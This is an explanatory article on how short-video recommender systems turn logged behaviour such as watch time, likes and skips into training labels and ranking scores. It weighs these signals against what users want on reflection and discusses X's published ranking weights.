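# How recommender systems learn from user behaviour, and whether they capture what users want on reflection

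## What a feed does, and what it means to want something on reflection

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as videos or posts, for each user. It chooses what appears on the main screen of most social apps, including in TikTok's For You feed, Facebook and Instagram Reels, and YouTube Shorts. Far more material exists than anyone could look at, so each person sees only the small part that the system picks. TikTok says it has more than one billion users a month.

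Many social apps began with a reverse-chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Instagram and Twitter switched to ranking by predicted behaviour in 2016, and Reddit did so in 2021, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a summary of a workshop between platform staff and academics. On a feed ranked this way, what a person sees depends mostly on what they, and others who behave like them, did before. Whether the result is what people want depends a good deal on what "want" means.

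### One request, step by step

When a user opens a short-video app or swipes past the last clip it has loaded, the phone requests videos from the platform's servers. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, handles more than 400,000 such requests a second and allows less than 500 milliseconds for each, according to its *OneRec Technical Report* (2025).

An accurate model is too slow to examine every video on the platform within that time limit, so a faster, less accurate one first narrows them to a list of candidates. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) puts the list at about 500 items out of potentially millions, after automated moderation has removed material the platform forbids. The number varies a lot. Facebook's Video tab works from about 1,000 candidates, according to Meta's *Facebook Video AI system*, while Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, updated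 in June 2026, gives a figure of roughly 10 to 100. Candidates for Reels come from accounts the user follows, and from videos and accounts similar to ones the user has recently watched or interacted with.

Next, more elaborate models predict how this user would react to each candidate. Each prediction is a number, such as a 12% chance of a like or an expected 20 seconds of watching. TikTok's predictions include the chance that the user will like, share, finish or skip the video, follow its author, or mark it "Not interested". The models base these numbers on patterns in how similar users reacted to similar videos. If enough people who finished bread-making videos also finished pottery videos, the models can predict that someone who finishes one kind will finish the other, without anyone writing a rule that links them.

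A formula, usually a weighted sum, then combines the predictions into a single ranking score. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, reproduces a simplified version from Thorburn and colleagues in which a like counts 1, a comment 3 and a share 10. A clip with a 20% chance of a like, 2% of a comment and 1% of a share scores 0.20 + 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.36. A second clip with chances of 10%, 1% and 4% scores 0.10 + 0.03 + 0.40 = 0.53 and ranks higher, although the user is only half as likely to like it. Whoever sets the weights judges how much each reaction is worth. Real formulas have many more terms, including penalties for probable clickbait and fake accounts.

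The system then adjusts the list as a whole. For example, TikTok replaces a high-scoring video if it is too similar to the videos next to it, such as when they use the same sound.

The user then watches one clip to the end, skips the next after two seconds and sends another to a friend. The app records these reactions as training data, the examples from which the next version of the model learns. As a result, the model gets direct evidence only about videos that an earlier version ranked highly enough to show.

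Engineers have begun to merge these steps. Kuaishou's OneRec uses a single model to produce the list of videos, instead of passing candidates from stage to stage, and in 2025 it handled about a quarter of requests in the company's main apps. It still learns from records such as playing time, likes and comments, so merging the steps doesn't settle what those records show about what users want.

### Words for behaviour, and for experiments

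Engagement is any action a user takes on an item, such as watching, liking, commenting or sharing, and includes time spent. Much of it is implicit feedback, which is behaviour, such as watching a clip twice, from which a system infers a preference the user did not state. Explicit feedback is what a user deliberately tells the system, such as a survey answer or a press of "Not interested". A like falls in between, since people press the button on purpose but may do so only to please the friend who posted. Feeds can draw on both kinds. Meta's *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) describes some predictions based on behaviour and others based on survey answers.

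An item-level survey covers one post or video and usually goes to a random sample of viewers. A user-level survey covers a person's overall experience during a session, a day or a week. A user control is a button or setting, such as "block" or a topic list, that changes what the feed will show later. "Not interested" is both a control and feedback.

Retention is whether and how often users come back. Platforms measure it with counts such as daily active users, the number of people who open the app on a given day. Retention differs from engagement, such as clicking, because users who return are choosing the platform as a whole rather than reacting to one item already on the screen.

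Platforms test a change to the feed with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to a group that gets the change or a group that does not, and compares the two. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms typically run these tests for one to two weeks before deciding whether to launch a change. Some effects take longer to appear, so platforms also keep holdouts, random groups of users who stay off a change for months. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, Cunningham and colleagues report, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks. After three months it had recovered and risen relative to a holdout group, so a two-week test would probably have counted the change as a loss.

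The claim that a platform "maximises watch time" can mean that watch time is a term in the ranking score, the metric used to decide whether a feature launches, a team's half-year target measured against a holdout, or a goal for the whole company. Cunningham and colleagues separate these four uses because people regularly confuse them. Any promise to serve users' deeper wishes is ambiguous in the same way.

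### An hour of clips

A woman opens a video app at eleven at night, meaning to watch for five minutes. She puts the phone down at midnight and wishes she had not watched. It is unclear whether she wanted to spend the hour this way, since she chose to keep watching but had not planned to and regretted it afterwards.

Suppose a woman spent an hour one night watching clips in a feed, most of them pet videos. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person does. By that standard, she wanted an hour of clips, and the feed should have another hour ready the next day. A stated preference is one that a person reports when asked. If a survey had appeared at half past eleven that night, she might well have asked for more clips. On a settings page that same week, she might have ticked science and history and left out pet videos. A reflective preference is one that a person holds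 after considering their goals, their values and how they want to spend their time. Perhaps she would like pet videos on the bus and nothing after eleven.

People's behaviour differed from their stated preferences even before short video existed. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) cites a study of Quickflix, a DVD rental service, in which customers did not watch films in the order they had added them to their queues.

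Brown explains why the behaviour is hard to interpret, following the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that nobody can recover a person's preferences from their choices alone. Suppose someone scrolls past one video and stops at the next for twelve seconds. Brown lists six possible explanations, all of which would leave the same twelve seconds in the log. The person may have enjoyed the second video and want more. It may only have caught their eye, and they may be indifferent between the two videos, wish they had watched the one they skipped, or think both are a waste of time. They may have watched because they hated it, or they may not have been looking at the screen because their spouse started talking.

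Asking people what they want would separate some of these cases, but they can answer without having thought about it much. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), who built a browser extension that prompts people to reflect while they scroll, distinguish stated from reflective preferences in *Compass*. A stated preference is one a user can give on demand. People often can't say clearly what they want from a feed, because it depends on competing goals that they have not yet worked out. A reflective preference emerges as a person keeps considering those goals, and it shifts as the goals shift. Short-video apps give little room for this. Barua and colleagues note that when something feels wrong, users usually scroll on without stopping to say what it is. The woman's answer at half past eleven is a stated preference, and whether it is also a reflective one depends on how she arrived at it.

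*Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) offers a rival definition that doesn't require users to actually reflect. It defines "considered" preferences as the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and sufficient self-control. This standard is clear, but nobody can log a hypothetical choice. Users can actually go through the process that Barua and colleagues describe, but prompting them to reflect may change what they want. Brown cites psychologists who argue that people construct some preferences only when asked. If that is right, two careful ways of asking could both be fair and still produce different answers.

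### Four things to measure

Before a platform can measure what users want after reflection, it has to choose what to ask them and when. There are at least four reasonable options.

Satisfaction right after viewing is the easiest measure to collect. Viewers give a star rating in a survey, or say whether the video was worth their time. Because they respond so soon, errors of memory hardly affect their answers, but they are still in the mood that kept them watching and may not have noticed how much time has passed.

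*Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) defines regret as the later judgement, made by comparing what one did with an imagined alternative, that something else would have been better. Regret therefore takes account of what the viewing displaced, which a star rating does not. The study followed 21 people, mostly undergraduates, through 1,445 social media sessions. The gap participants perceived between intended and actual time predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did, and the effect of length halved when both were in the same model.

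A platform can also ask users whether they would like to see more videos like this one. Of the four, a feed can act on this one most directly, but the answer is easy to misread as a judgement of the video. Someone who has just fixed a dripping tap has no use for a second repair video, however good the first was.

The fourth candidate, endorsement of one's own desires, comes from philosophy. In a 1971 paper on free will, Harry Frankfurt observed that people have desires about their own desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as watch another clip. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. Frankfurt used the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. A physician who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand the patients better, without wanting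 to take it. The physician then has a second-order desire but not a second-order volition.

The woman at midnight wants both to sleep and to keep watching, and she plausibly wants her desire for sleep to determine what she does. She keeps watching anyway, like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who takes the drug but regards the craving as a force other than his own.

Frankfurt described two more addicts, and both pose problems for a feed built on endorsement. The "wanton" addict has no view about which of his desires he should act on. A viewer like him has nothing to report, and if a survey forces him to answer, he will make something up. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would do what he could to restore it if it faded. If a viewer likewise cannot stop watching and is glad of it, his feed would get a perfect score for endorsement.

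Teaching notes from Pomona College raise two objections to the theory. The first is that second-order desires may not always be what a person really wants. A student who loves drawing tutorials, but wishes under pressure from her parents that she preferred accountancy, may be truer to herself if she ignores that wish. The second is that there is no clear reason to stop at the second order, since a person could have desires about those desires too. Frankfurt's answer to the second was that someone who identifies decisively with a desire has settled the matter at every higher level. This seems adequate for decisive people but offers less for those who are still torn, who are the users for whom a feed most needs guidance. Frankfurt also allowed that people can form second-order volitions on a whim or without thinking, so an endorsed desire is not automatically a reflective preference in the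 sense Barua and colleagues intend.

Behaviour is sometimes evidence of what people endorse. Brown describes an experiment by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which people could set limits on their phone use that they could not easily override. Without being paid to, 78% set limits that constrained them and kept using them into the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. People who set such limits show which of their conflicting desires they want to act on, though only for whole apps and not for single videos.

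Writers on recommender systems call preferences about preferences "meta-preferences". A feed often changes people's preferences in the process of learning them, and *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that any remedy for manipulation has to take meta-preferences into account.

The four measures can disagree about a single video. Here are three clips from the woman's hour, with answers she might give.

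| Clip | Satisfied right after? | Regret next morning? | More like this? | Glad to be moved by the desire to watch it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A comedian, at ten to midnight | Yes | Yes, it cost her sleep | Yes | Yes, she values her love of comedy |
| A quarrel between celebrities | Yes | No, it took 20 seconds | Yes | No, she wishes it did not interest her |
| A report on a flood | No, it upset her | No | No, one was enough | Yes, she wants to care about such news |

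Her answers can differ without her being confused, because each is about something different. Satisfaction is about the clip, regret is about how else she could have spent the evening, the wish for more is about tomorrow's feed, and endorsement is about the sort of person she is trying to be. A feed that learned only from satisfaction would rank the flood report low, and one that learned only from regret would withhold the comedian and still show her the quarrel.

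Field research gives some reason to expect such splits. Ahmed and colleagues cite a study by Cho and colleagues in which most of the sessions people regretted had begun with a meaningful purpose and turned into mindless viewing partway through. The same person could then honestly give opposite answers to a survey after an early clip and a question the next morning.

*So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (2018) observes that it is easy to criticise companies for equating engagement with true preferences, but much less obvious what good alternative metrics look like. Part of the difficulty is that the alternatives measure different things. A viewer might love a clip at midnight, regret watching it the next morning and still want more like it. A builder has to decide which of these responses the feed should serve before collecting any survey answers, and an auditor needs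 to know what the builder chose before judging the result.

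## Recording what users do and turning it into training labels

To train a model on an app's log of what people do, engineers must first turn the log into labels, which are the answers the model learns to predict, such as "finished" or "watched for 9 seconds". Choosing a different label can reverse how two videos rank, even with the same log.

### What platforms log

Platforms publish partial lists of the signals they use. TikTok says it uses the videos a user recently watched, finished, liked or skipped, and the accounts they follow. Its models also predict whether the user will save a video as a favourite, visit the author's profile or tap the soundtrack. On a help page that covers its Shorts feed, YouTube lists watch history, searches, subscriptions, likes, dislikes, survey ratings and presses of "Not interested". In a blog post, YouTube adds clicks and shares, and says its system learns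 from more than 80 billion signals every day.

Meta ties its signals to particular predictions. *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system* describes a model that predicts whether someone will watch less than three seconds of a reel. The model uses how often other users watched at least three seconds and how often people dismissed the reel. *Instagram Feed AI system* lists time spent on a post, turning on the sound, and taps on the reshare button over the past 28 days. *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* adds how many viewers went on to the author's profile. It also includes a score for how informative a post is, which comes from a language model rather than user behaviour.

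People produce each of these signals for reasons other than enjoyment.

| Signal | Platforms that document it, for example | What else may explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Watch time | TikTok, YouTube, Instagram, Kuaishou | The video was long, or the viewer looked away |
| Completion | TikTok | The video was short |
| Rewatching | Neither TikTok nor YouTube lists it separately, but it appears as watch time longer than the video | The clip looped while the viewer read the comments |
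| Skip | TikTok, Instagram | The viewer had seen it before, or got what they needed in two seconds |
| Like | TikTok, YouTube, Kuaishou | A friend posted it |
| Comment | TikTok, Kuaishou | The video made the viewer angry |
| Share | TikTok, YouTube, Instagram | The viewer wanted to mock it |
| Follow or subscription | TikTok, YouTube | The viewer wanted to support someone they know |
| Profile visit | TikTok, Instagram | The viewer doubted the author's claims |
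| Search | YouTube | The viewer had a question they needed to answer only once |

Some users also like or skip videos on purpose to train the feed, whatever they think of the video in front of them.

### Why short video yields so much data

When a person clicks on one video on a page of thumbnails, the log can't show whether they rejected the others or never noticed them. A short-video app fills the screen with one video and plays it automatically. The viewer has to swipe to leave it, so the app records a viewing time for every video it shows, and each swipe is a judgement of some kind. The app can therefore adapt its feed to people who haven't told it what they like. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out in *When 'For You' Isn't For You* that other social apps ask new users whom they want to follow, while TikTok starts by inferring interests from signals such as how long they watch.

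Short-video apps can record a large number of views from each user. Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues (2024) collected the viewing histories of 347 TikTok users for *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations*. The median participant watched about 90 videos a day, and the median time spent was 27 minutes. Someone who watched one film a night would take three months to produce as many records as that participant did in a day.

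Most of these records contain only a viewing time. The donated histories contain 9.2 million views, 1.1 million likes and 52,000 comments, or roughly one like for every 8 views and one comment for every 176. A platform that trained only on deliberate actions would have little data for most videos and most users, which is why platforms rely so heavily on watch time.

### From a log to a label

Even measuring watch time requires some decisions. The files that TikTok gives users show when each video started but not when the person stopped watching. Zannettou and colleagues therefore took the gap between one start and the next as the viewing time. Some gaps were breaks when the person had put the phone down, so the researchers used a statistical method to separate breaks from viewing, which gave a cut-off of 105 seconds. This rule would count someone who watched a three-minute video to the end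 as having taken a break. That had little effect on the study, because 98.5% of the gaps were shorter than the cut-off, but the rule would fail on an app full of longer videos.

A platform can record directly when a user stops watching a video, but its engineers still have to choose how to turn that into a label. They can keep the number of seconds watched, divide it by the video's length, or reduce it to yes or no, as Meta does when it records whether someone watched for three seconds. They also have to decide how to label missing responses. If a user saw a video and did not press like, "no like" is a reasonable label, but if the app never showed the user a survey, the satisfaction label should be left blank rather than recorded as "not satisfied".

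### Nine seconds of one video, thirty of another

Suppose a user watches 9 seconds of a 10-second clip, then 30 seconds of a 3-minute video. Which one counts as preferred depends on which of three common labels the system uses. The percentages in the bottom row are invented for illustration.

| Label | 10-second clip | 3-minute video | Which scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds watched | 9 | 30 | The 3-minute video |
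| Share completed | 90% | 17% | The 10-second clip |
| Rank among videos of equal length | Longer than 45% of viewings | Longer than 80% of viewings | The 3-minute video |

A feed trained on seconds watched favours long videos, because nobody can spend 30 seconds on a 10-second clip without replaying it, while one trained on completion favours short videos. Creators who notice either tendency have a reason to make their videos longer or shorter, even if that doesn't make them better.

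Ranking each viewing against others of the same length removes both advantages. In the example, most people finish a 10-second clip almost by default, so 9 seconds is slightly below the middle. Most people leave a 3-minute video early, so 30 seconds is a good sign. Zhan and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in 2022, according to *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). But ranking within each length gives every length the same average score, so the label hides any real preference users have for longer videos.

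*Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) summarises several other corrections. One estimates how long the viewer would have kept watching if the video had not ended. Another compares the viewing time with what is typical for that user and that video. A third tries to subtract the seconds people spend before they realise they are not interested, since a slow introduction can hold viewers who then leave disappointed.

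### Selection and position

Correcting for length does not remove selection bias, which arises because the log only records responses to videos that the feed showed. Suppose a feed shows a user 90 pet videos and 10 science videos, and she finishes half of the videos of each kind. The log then holds 45 finished pet videos and 5 finished science videos. A model that learns from raw counts will rate pets higher, show her more of them, and collect more evidence about pets. Using the completion rate instead of the count helps, but the 10 science videos may not be typical of science videos, since an earlier model picked them.

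One remedy is to weight each viewing by the inverse of the chance that the feed would show that video. A viewing of a video with a 1-in-10 chance counts ten times, and one with a 1-in-2 chance counts twice. This makes up for videos that the feed showed rarely, although a few viewings with very large weights can dominate the training. Weighting can't make up for videos that had no chance of being shown, so the platform has to show some videos at random and accept that users will find many of them dull. KuaiRand, a public dataset from Kuaishou that Zou and colleagues used, includes videos shown this way.

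Position bias arises because people react to where an item appears as well as to what it is. On a list, the top item gets clicks partly because people see it first. In a full-screen feed, each video fills the screen, but its place in the session still matters because viewers are more tired by the sixtieth clip than by the third. Engineers can include position as an input during training, so that the model attributes part of the reaction to it, and then assign every candidate the same position when comparing them.

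### Estimating a hidden value behind several signals

In September 2026, Chang and colleagues published a model for YouTube Shorts that handles several of these problems together. They treat every behaviour as a noisy measurement of what they call latent value, which is how much a video is worth to a user at that moment and does not appear in any log.

The model predicts each reaction, such as finishing, liking or disliking, by adding two parts. A baseline uses only the length of the video, the user's general habits and the circumstances of the session. It knows nothing about whether the video suits the user. The other part uses all the information available and condenses it into three hidden numbers. The sum gives the log-odds of the reaction, a scale on which adding a fixed amount multiplies the odds by a fixed factor:

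log-odds of a reaction = baseline + advantage from the hidden numbers

For example, suppose the baseline gives a user a 60% chance of finishing a 10-second clip and a 5% chance of finishing a 3-minute video. Adding the hidden numbers raises these chances to 75% and 10%. The odds of finishing the clip double, from 1.5 to 3, while the odds of finishing the video rise by a factor of about 2.1. The video therefore has a slightly greater advantage, although the user is much less likely to finish it.

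The hidden numbers could still capture the effect of length, because they are based on information that includes length. To discourage this, Chang and colleagues train the baseline separately and hold it fixed while the other part learns. The hidden numbers can then improve the predictions only by explaining what the baseline missed.

The model uses three numbers because people can watch a video for the same time and feel differently about it. One viewer finishes it and scrolls on, another finishes it and presses like, and a third finishes it and presses dislike. The first number represents consumption, the second the tendency to respond actively, and the third valence, meaning whether the response is positive or negative. Predictions about watching use only the consumption number, while predictions about likes, dislikes and survey answers use the other two. When the system ranks videos,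 it leaves out the tendency to respond, because a response can be either positive or negative.

The new model replaced an existing one at an early scoring stage. The table compares their predictions on past data. For completion, likes and dislikes, a score from 0 to 1 measures how well a model picks out the cases where the reaction occurred.

| Prediction | Existing model | Hidden-value model | Better |
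|---|---|---|---|
| Watch time (size of error) | 24.47 | 23.35 | New |
| Completion | 0.6898 | 0.6722 | Existing |
| Like | 0.2522 | 0.3190 | New |
| Dislike | 0.0038 | 0.0054 | New |

In a 14-day A/B test, the model raised YouTube's "primary viewer enjoyment metric" by 2.67%, with no clear change in the measures that the team wanted to protect. Chang and colleagues do not define this metric, which could come from surveys, behaviour or both, so the result shows that the model improved something YouTube cares about but not that users were happier. The hidden value, valence, is also hard to check because no one observes it. When Chang and colleagues trained the model three times from scratch, videos that users had liked and videos that drew negative feedback differed in valence by 1.7 to 2.0 standard deviations each time. This is good evidence that the valence estimates are stable, but weaker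 evidence that they reflect considered preferences, because the model learned valence partly from likes and negative feedback.

### How much of the feed responds to the user

Outsiders cannot see a platform's labels, but they can study what the feed shows and how people react. Zannettou and colleagues collected TikTok histories from July 2020 to February 2022, so their data cover an earlier version of the platform. They used European data protection law, which lets people request their own records, and paid participants up to $20. They advertised in the United States, but 52% of participants were in Africa, and 91% were 34 or younger.

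Participants watched 45% of the TikTok videos they were shown to the end. They left 24% before a fifth of the video had played and 40% before the halfway point. No participant finished more than 65% of their videos. Over participants' first 120 active days, their average time on the app rose from about 29 minutes a day to more than 50, and they liked a larger share of videos. The share they finished stayed about the same. If completion measures how well the feed matches people's interests, the match barely improved over that period. Zannettou and colleagues suggest that completion may be hard to predict, or that TikTok may mix in videos people will skip because an unpredictable supply of good ones keeps them coming back. The viewing histories don't show which explanation is right.

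*TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) used the same histories to estimate how much of the feed was personalised. The researchers took the first 1,000 videos of 220 users and looked for links to the user's earlier behaviour, such as a hashtag shared with a video the user had recently liked or finished. A little over half of the videos had such a link. Some links occur by chance, so the researchers shuffled videos between users and found links for about 20%. After allowing for these chance links, they concluded that TikTok personalised between 30% and 50% of the videos. The rest probably served to test new interests or add variety.

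They also found that users with the most personalised feeds liked 14% of their videos, compared with 3% for users with the least, and concluded that likes and follows were the main drivers of personalisation. The reasoning is partly circular, because the method counts a video as personalised if it resembles something the user liked, so people who like more videos will tend to have more videos counted as personalised.

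A later experiment points the other way. For *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) ran pairs of automated accounts in January and February 2025, with the accounts in each pair differing in one kind of behaviour. Watching had the strongest effect on the feed, ahead of follows and likes, and about 36% of videos matched the accounts' assigned interests. Watching a matching video four times had a strong effect, while stopping before the end had little. However, TikTok's records for most of these accounts contained none of the likes and follows made through the website. If the feed never received those actions, the experiment could not measure their effect.

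### Watching without wanting to

The donated histories show that people left 40% of videos before halfway, but not whether they minded. Zou and colleagues studied a state they call tolerance, in which someone starts an item out of curiosity, carries on after realising it is not what they wanted, and then feels they wasted their time. Most systems record a click and some watch time, and so count the item as a success.

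Two surveys, run mainly through a Chinese website for software developers, together produced 8,435 valid responses. In one, 88% agreed that watching much less of a video than usual, by skimming it or speeding it up, suggests a lack of real interest. In the other, 59% said they felt frustrated or annoyed after spending a long time on something that turned out not to interest them, and 70% said they would eventually leave a platform where this kept happening. The 70% figure is a prediction, and people often overestimate how readily they would quit.

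The researchers then looked for tolerance in logs. On the shopping site Taobao, they counted clicks that led to neither a purchase nor a saved item. On Kuaishou, they counted views in which the user watched a smaller share of the video than their average. On both, users with more of this behaviour in one week were more likely to be less active the next. The connection may not be causal, because someone already losing interest in an app will probably watch less of each video and open fewer videos.

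The online experiments come closer to showing cause. They ran on a Chinese video platform, in a two-column list where users click to start a video. The existing model treated every click as a positive example. In the new versions, a click counted fully only if the user then watched a larger share of the video than their average. Two tests counted the shallower viewings as negative examples. The other two counted them as weak positives, with less weight the further the viewing fell below the user's average. Each test ran for seven days with about 80,000 users and a control group of similar size.

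| Test | Shallow viewings counted as | Change in next-day retention | Change in time on the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–26 April 2024 | Negative | +0.67% | −1.18% |
| 28 April–4 May 2024 | Negative | +0.36% | −1.28% |
| 21–27 August 2024 | Weak positive | +0.15% | +0.03% |
| 15–21 September 2024 | Weak positive | +0.58% | −1.77% |

Average retention rose in all four tests, while time on the platform fell in three. A team that judged the change by time spent would have rejected it. The daily results varied far more than the averages, from −1.82% to +2.70% within the August test alone, so no single test is convincing. The four tests together are more convincing, because retention was higher on 21 of the 28 days.

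The label would need changes before it suited a full-screen feed. A click shows some initial curiosity, but videos in such a feed start by themselves, and a viewer who swipes after one second has rejected the video with almost no effort. Counting that swipe as tolerance would mix immediate rejections with cases where the viewer gave the video a chance and was disappointed. The label also brings back the duration problem, because a user who normally watches 60% of a video will fall below average after 30 seconds of a 3-minute video but above it after 7 seconds of a 10-second clip. It also still counts a video as a success when someone watches to the end but dislikes it throughout.

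### Checks for a misleading label

Chang and colleagues used their baseline to test how well labels can be predicted without any information about whether the video suits the user. The baseline used only the video's length, the user's habits and the session. It scored 0.186 at predicting likes, compared with 0.252 for the existing model, which used far more information. Much of what a like records is therefore whether the user tends to press the button. For completion, the baseline scored only 0.307, compared with the existing model's 0.690, so completion on Shorts depends much more on the particular video.

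Engineers should also break the results down by video length. In the Shorts model, predicted watch time rises with the length of the video, while the consumption number used for ranking stays roughly flat, as it should if the correction works. The new model scored lower than the old one on completion overall, but it did better on videos over 60 seconds and worse on shorter ones. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that the old model had exploited the high completion rates of short videos. The results would look much the same if the new model were simply worse at judging short videos, and the breakdown alone can't show which explanation is right.

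Some labels are wrong because of errors in the log. Mosnar and colleagues requested the data TikTok held on their accounts, compared it with what the accounts had done, and found that likes were missing. Platform staff can run the same check with test accounts. In the donated histories, every participant's likes were missing for the same two months, probably because of a technical fault. A model trained on data from that period would have learned to predict that users never like a video.

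The choice of cut-off can also introduce error. If a finding disappears when the cut-off moves a little, it probably reflects the cut-off more than users' behaviour. Zannettou and colleagues repeated their analysis with cut-offs for a "finished" video ranging from 50% to 90% watched, and attention was still flat over time.

Two labels can favour different videos. Zannettou and colleagues found that participants finished 38–42% of videos from accounts they followed and 44–46% of videos from other accounts, but liked a larger share of the videos from accounts they followed. A feed trained on completion would therefore show fewer videos from followed accounts than one trained on likes. Both labels are questionable here, because videos from followed accounts ran slightly longer, which lowers completion, and people like their friends' posts partly to be kind.

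## Combining predictions into one ranking score

Completion and likes can favour different videos, and the weights in the ranking score decide which of them counts for more.

### One model, many predictions

Engineers more often train one model with several outputs than a separate model for each reaction. They do this because a user's history contains clues that help predict all the reactions, and because rare reactions, such as reports, provide few examples for a separate model to learn from.

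X, formerly Twitter, ranks its For You feed by combining predictions about how a user will respond to each post into one score. It is the only major social network to have published parts of its ranking code. *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the guide that Elon Musk's AI company xAI supplies with the code, describes a model called Phoenix, which uses a user's recent activity to estimate the probability that they will take each of 15 actions in response to a post. Eleven of these actions raise the post's score: liking, replying, reposting, quoting, clicking on the post, visiting the author's profile, watching a video, enlarging a photo, sharing, lingering on the post and following the author. The other four lower it: pressing "Not interested", blocking or muting the author, and reporting the post.

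The score is then:

score = sum, over all actions, of (weight × predicted probability of the action)

The four unwelcome actions have negative weights. Each probability is specific to one viewer. A post scores well if this viewer is predicted to be likely to like it, and 10,000 existing likes don't add to the score directly.

Keeping the weights outside the model lets a team edit them, as a short list of numbers, without retraining it. Retraining would be slow to repeat for every change, because the model needs a lot of data and computing to estimate how likely each reaction is. Twitter stored its weights apart from its code because it adjusted them so often, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2023.

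### Two videos and two sets of weights

Suppose a feed has to choose between two videos for a user, and its model has made three predictions about each. The numbers are invented.

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the user finishes it | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Chance of a like | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Chance of "Not interested" | 0.03 | 0.005 |
| Score with weights 1, 1 and −1 | 0.59 | 0.395 |
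| Score with weights 1, 5 and −10 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

With the first set of weights, A scores 0.60 + 0.02 − 0.03 = 0.59, well above B. With the second set, the same predictions give A a score of 0.60 + 0.10 − 0.30 = 0.40 and B a score of 0.35 + 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.55, so B ranks above A.

If each video were shown to 1,000 similar users, choosing A over B would bring 250 more finished viewings, 30 fewer likes and 25 more presses of "Not interested". Better predictions would make these numbers more accurate, but whether the trade is a good one depends on what the feed is for. If a finished viewing is worth 1 and a like is worth 5, A ranks higher when the penalty for "Not interested" is below 4, and B ranks higher when it is above 4. A team that sets the penalty at 3 would therefore rank the videos differently from a team that sets it at 10, because they disagree about how bad it is to show someone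 an unwanted video.

A heavy weight also magnifies the model's mistakes. If the true chance that the user would press "Not interested" on A were 1.5% rather than 3%, the two videos would tie under the second set of weights. An error of 1.5 percentage points in the chance of finishing would barely matter. Engineers who put large weights on rare reactions therefore need to check that the model's predictions of those reactions match what users later do.

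### What X has published

Twitter first released its code and weights on 31 March 2023. Narayanan wrote that no major platform had published its engagement formula before. A like counted 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 27, and a reply that the post's author responded to 75, according to NYU CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*. Twitter soon halved the weight of a reply to 13.5 and left the weights of likes and reposts unchanged, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*.

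On 20 January 2026, xAI published the code of a rebuilt system. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that Musk had promised to release all the code that determines which posts users see, and to do so again every four weeks. The next major update came almost four months later, on 15 May. It added a small trained version of Phoenix that outsiders could run, the code that places adverts, and classifiers for spam and posts that break the rules. The guide gave the formula and the list of actions but no values for the weights. Readers could see that a likely reply raised a post's score and a likely report lowered it, but not how the two effects compared in size. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the early 2026 code "redacted" and said the same of the 2023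 release.

X added the weights on 13 August 2026. The table compares some of them, as listed in Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026), with those from 2023. The negative weights for 2023 come from Tweet Hunter's *Understanding the X Algorithm*. A dash means these lists give no figure.

| Predicted action | Twitter, 2023 | X, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
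| Reply | 27, then 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author responds to | 75 | – |
| Follow the author | – | 4 |
| Copy the post's link | – | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74, as one prediction with block and mute | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −74, as above | −58.8 |
| Block the author | −74, as above | −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

According to *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the repository, X still withholds the full Phoenix model's trained parameters, the advertising auction and the way X assembles each user's history. Outsiders therefore know the weights but have to guess the probabilities they multiply. Publishing code also doesn't prove that X's servers run it, as several readers objected under Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

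### How to read a list of weights

Each weight multiplies a predicted probability, so the ratio of two weights doesn't show how many likes one report cancels. Soon after the August release, people began to repeat that the number was 468, which they got by dividing the size of the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5. X's developers added a note to the code the next day to correct them. The average predicted chance of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so reports would have no visible effect on the score without a very large weight. If a viewer has a 2% chance of liking a post and a 0.002% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.01 to the score and the report takes away about 0.005.

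On X, a copied link counts 40 times as much as a like, but a 0.1% chance of copying the link adds 0.02 to a post's score, the same as a 4% chance of a like. Whether a creator should pursue copied links or likes therefore depends on which chance is easier to raise. This weakens Social Media Today's conclusion that the best way to reach more people is to aim for re-sharing, which it based on the difference in weights.

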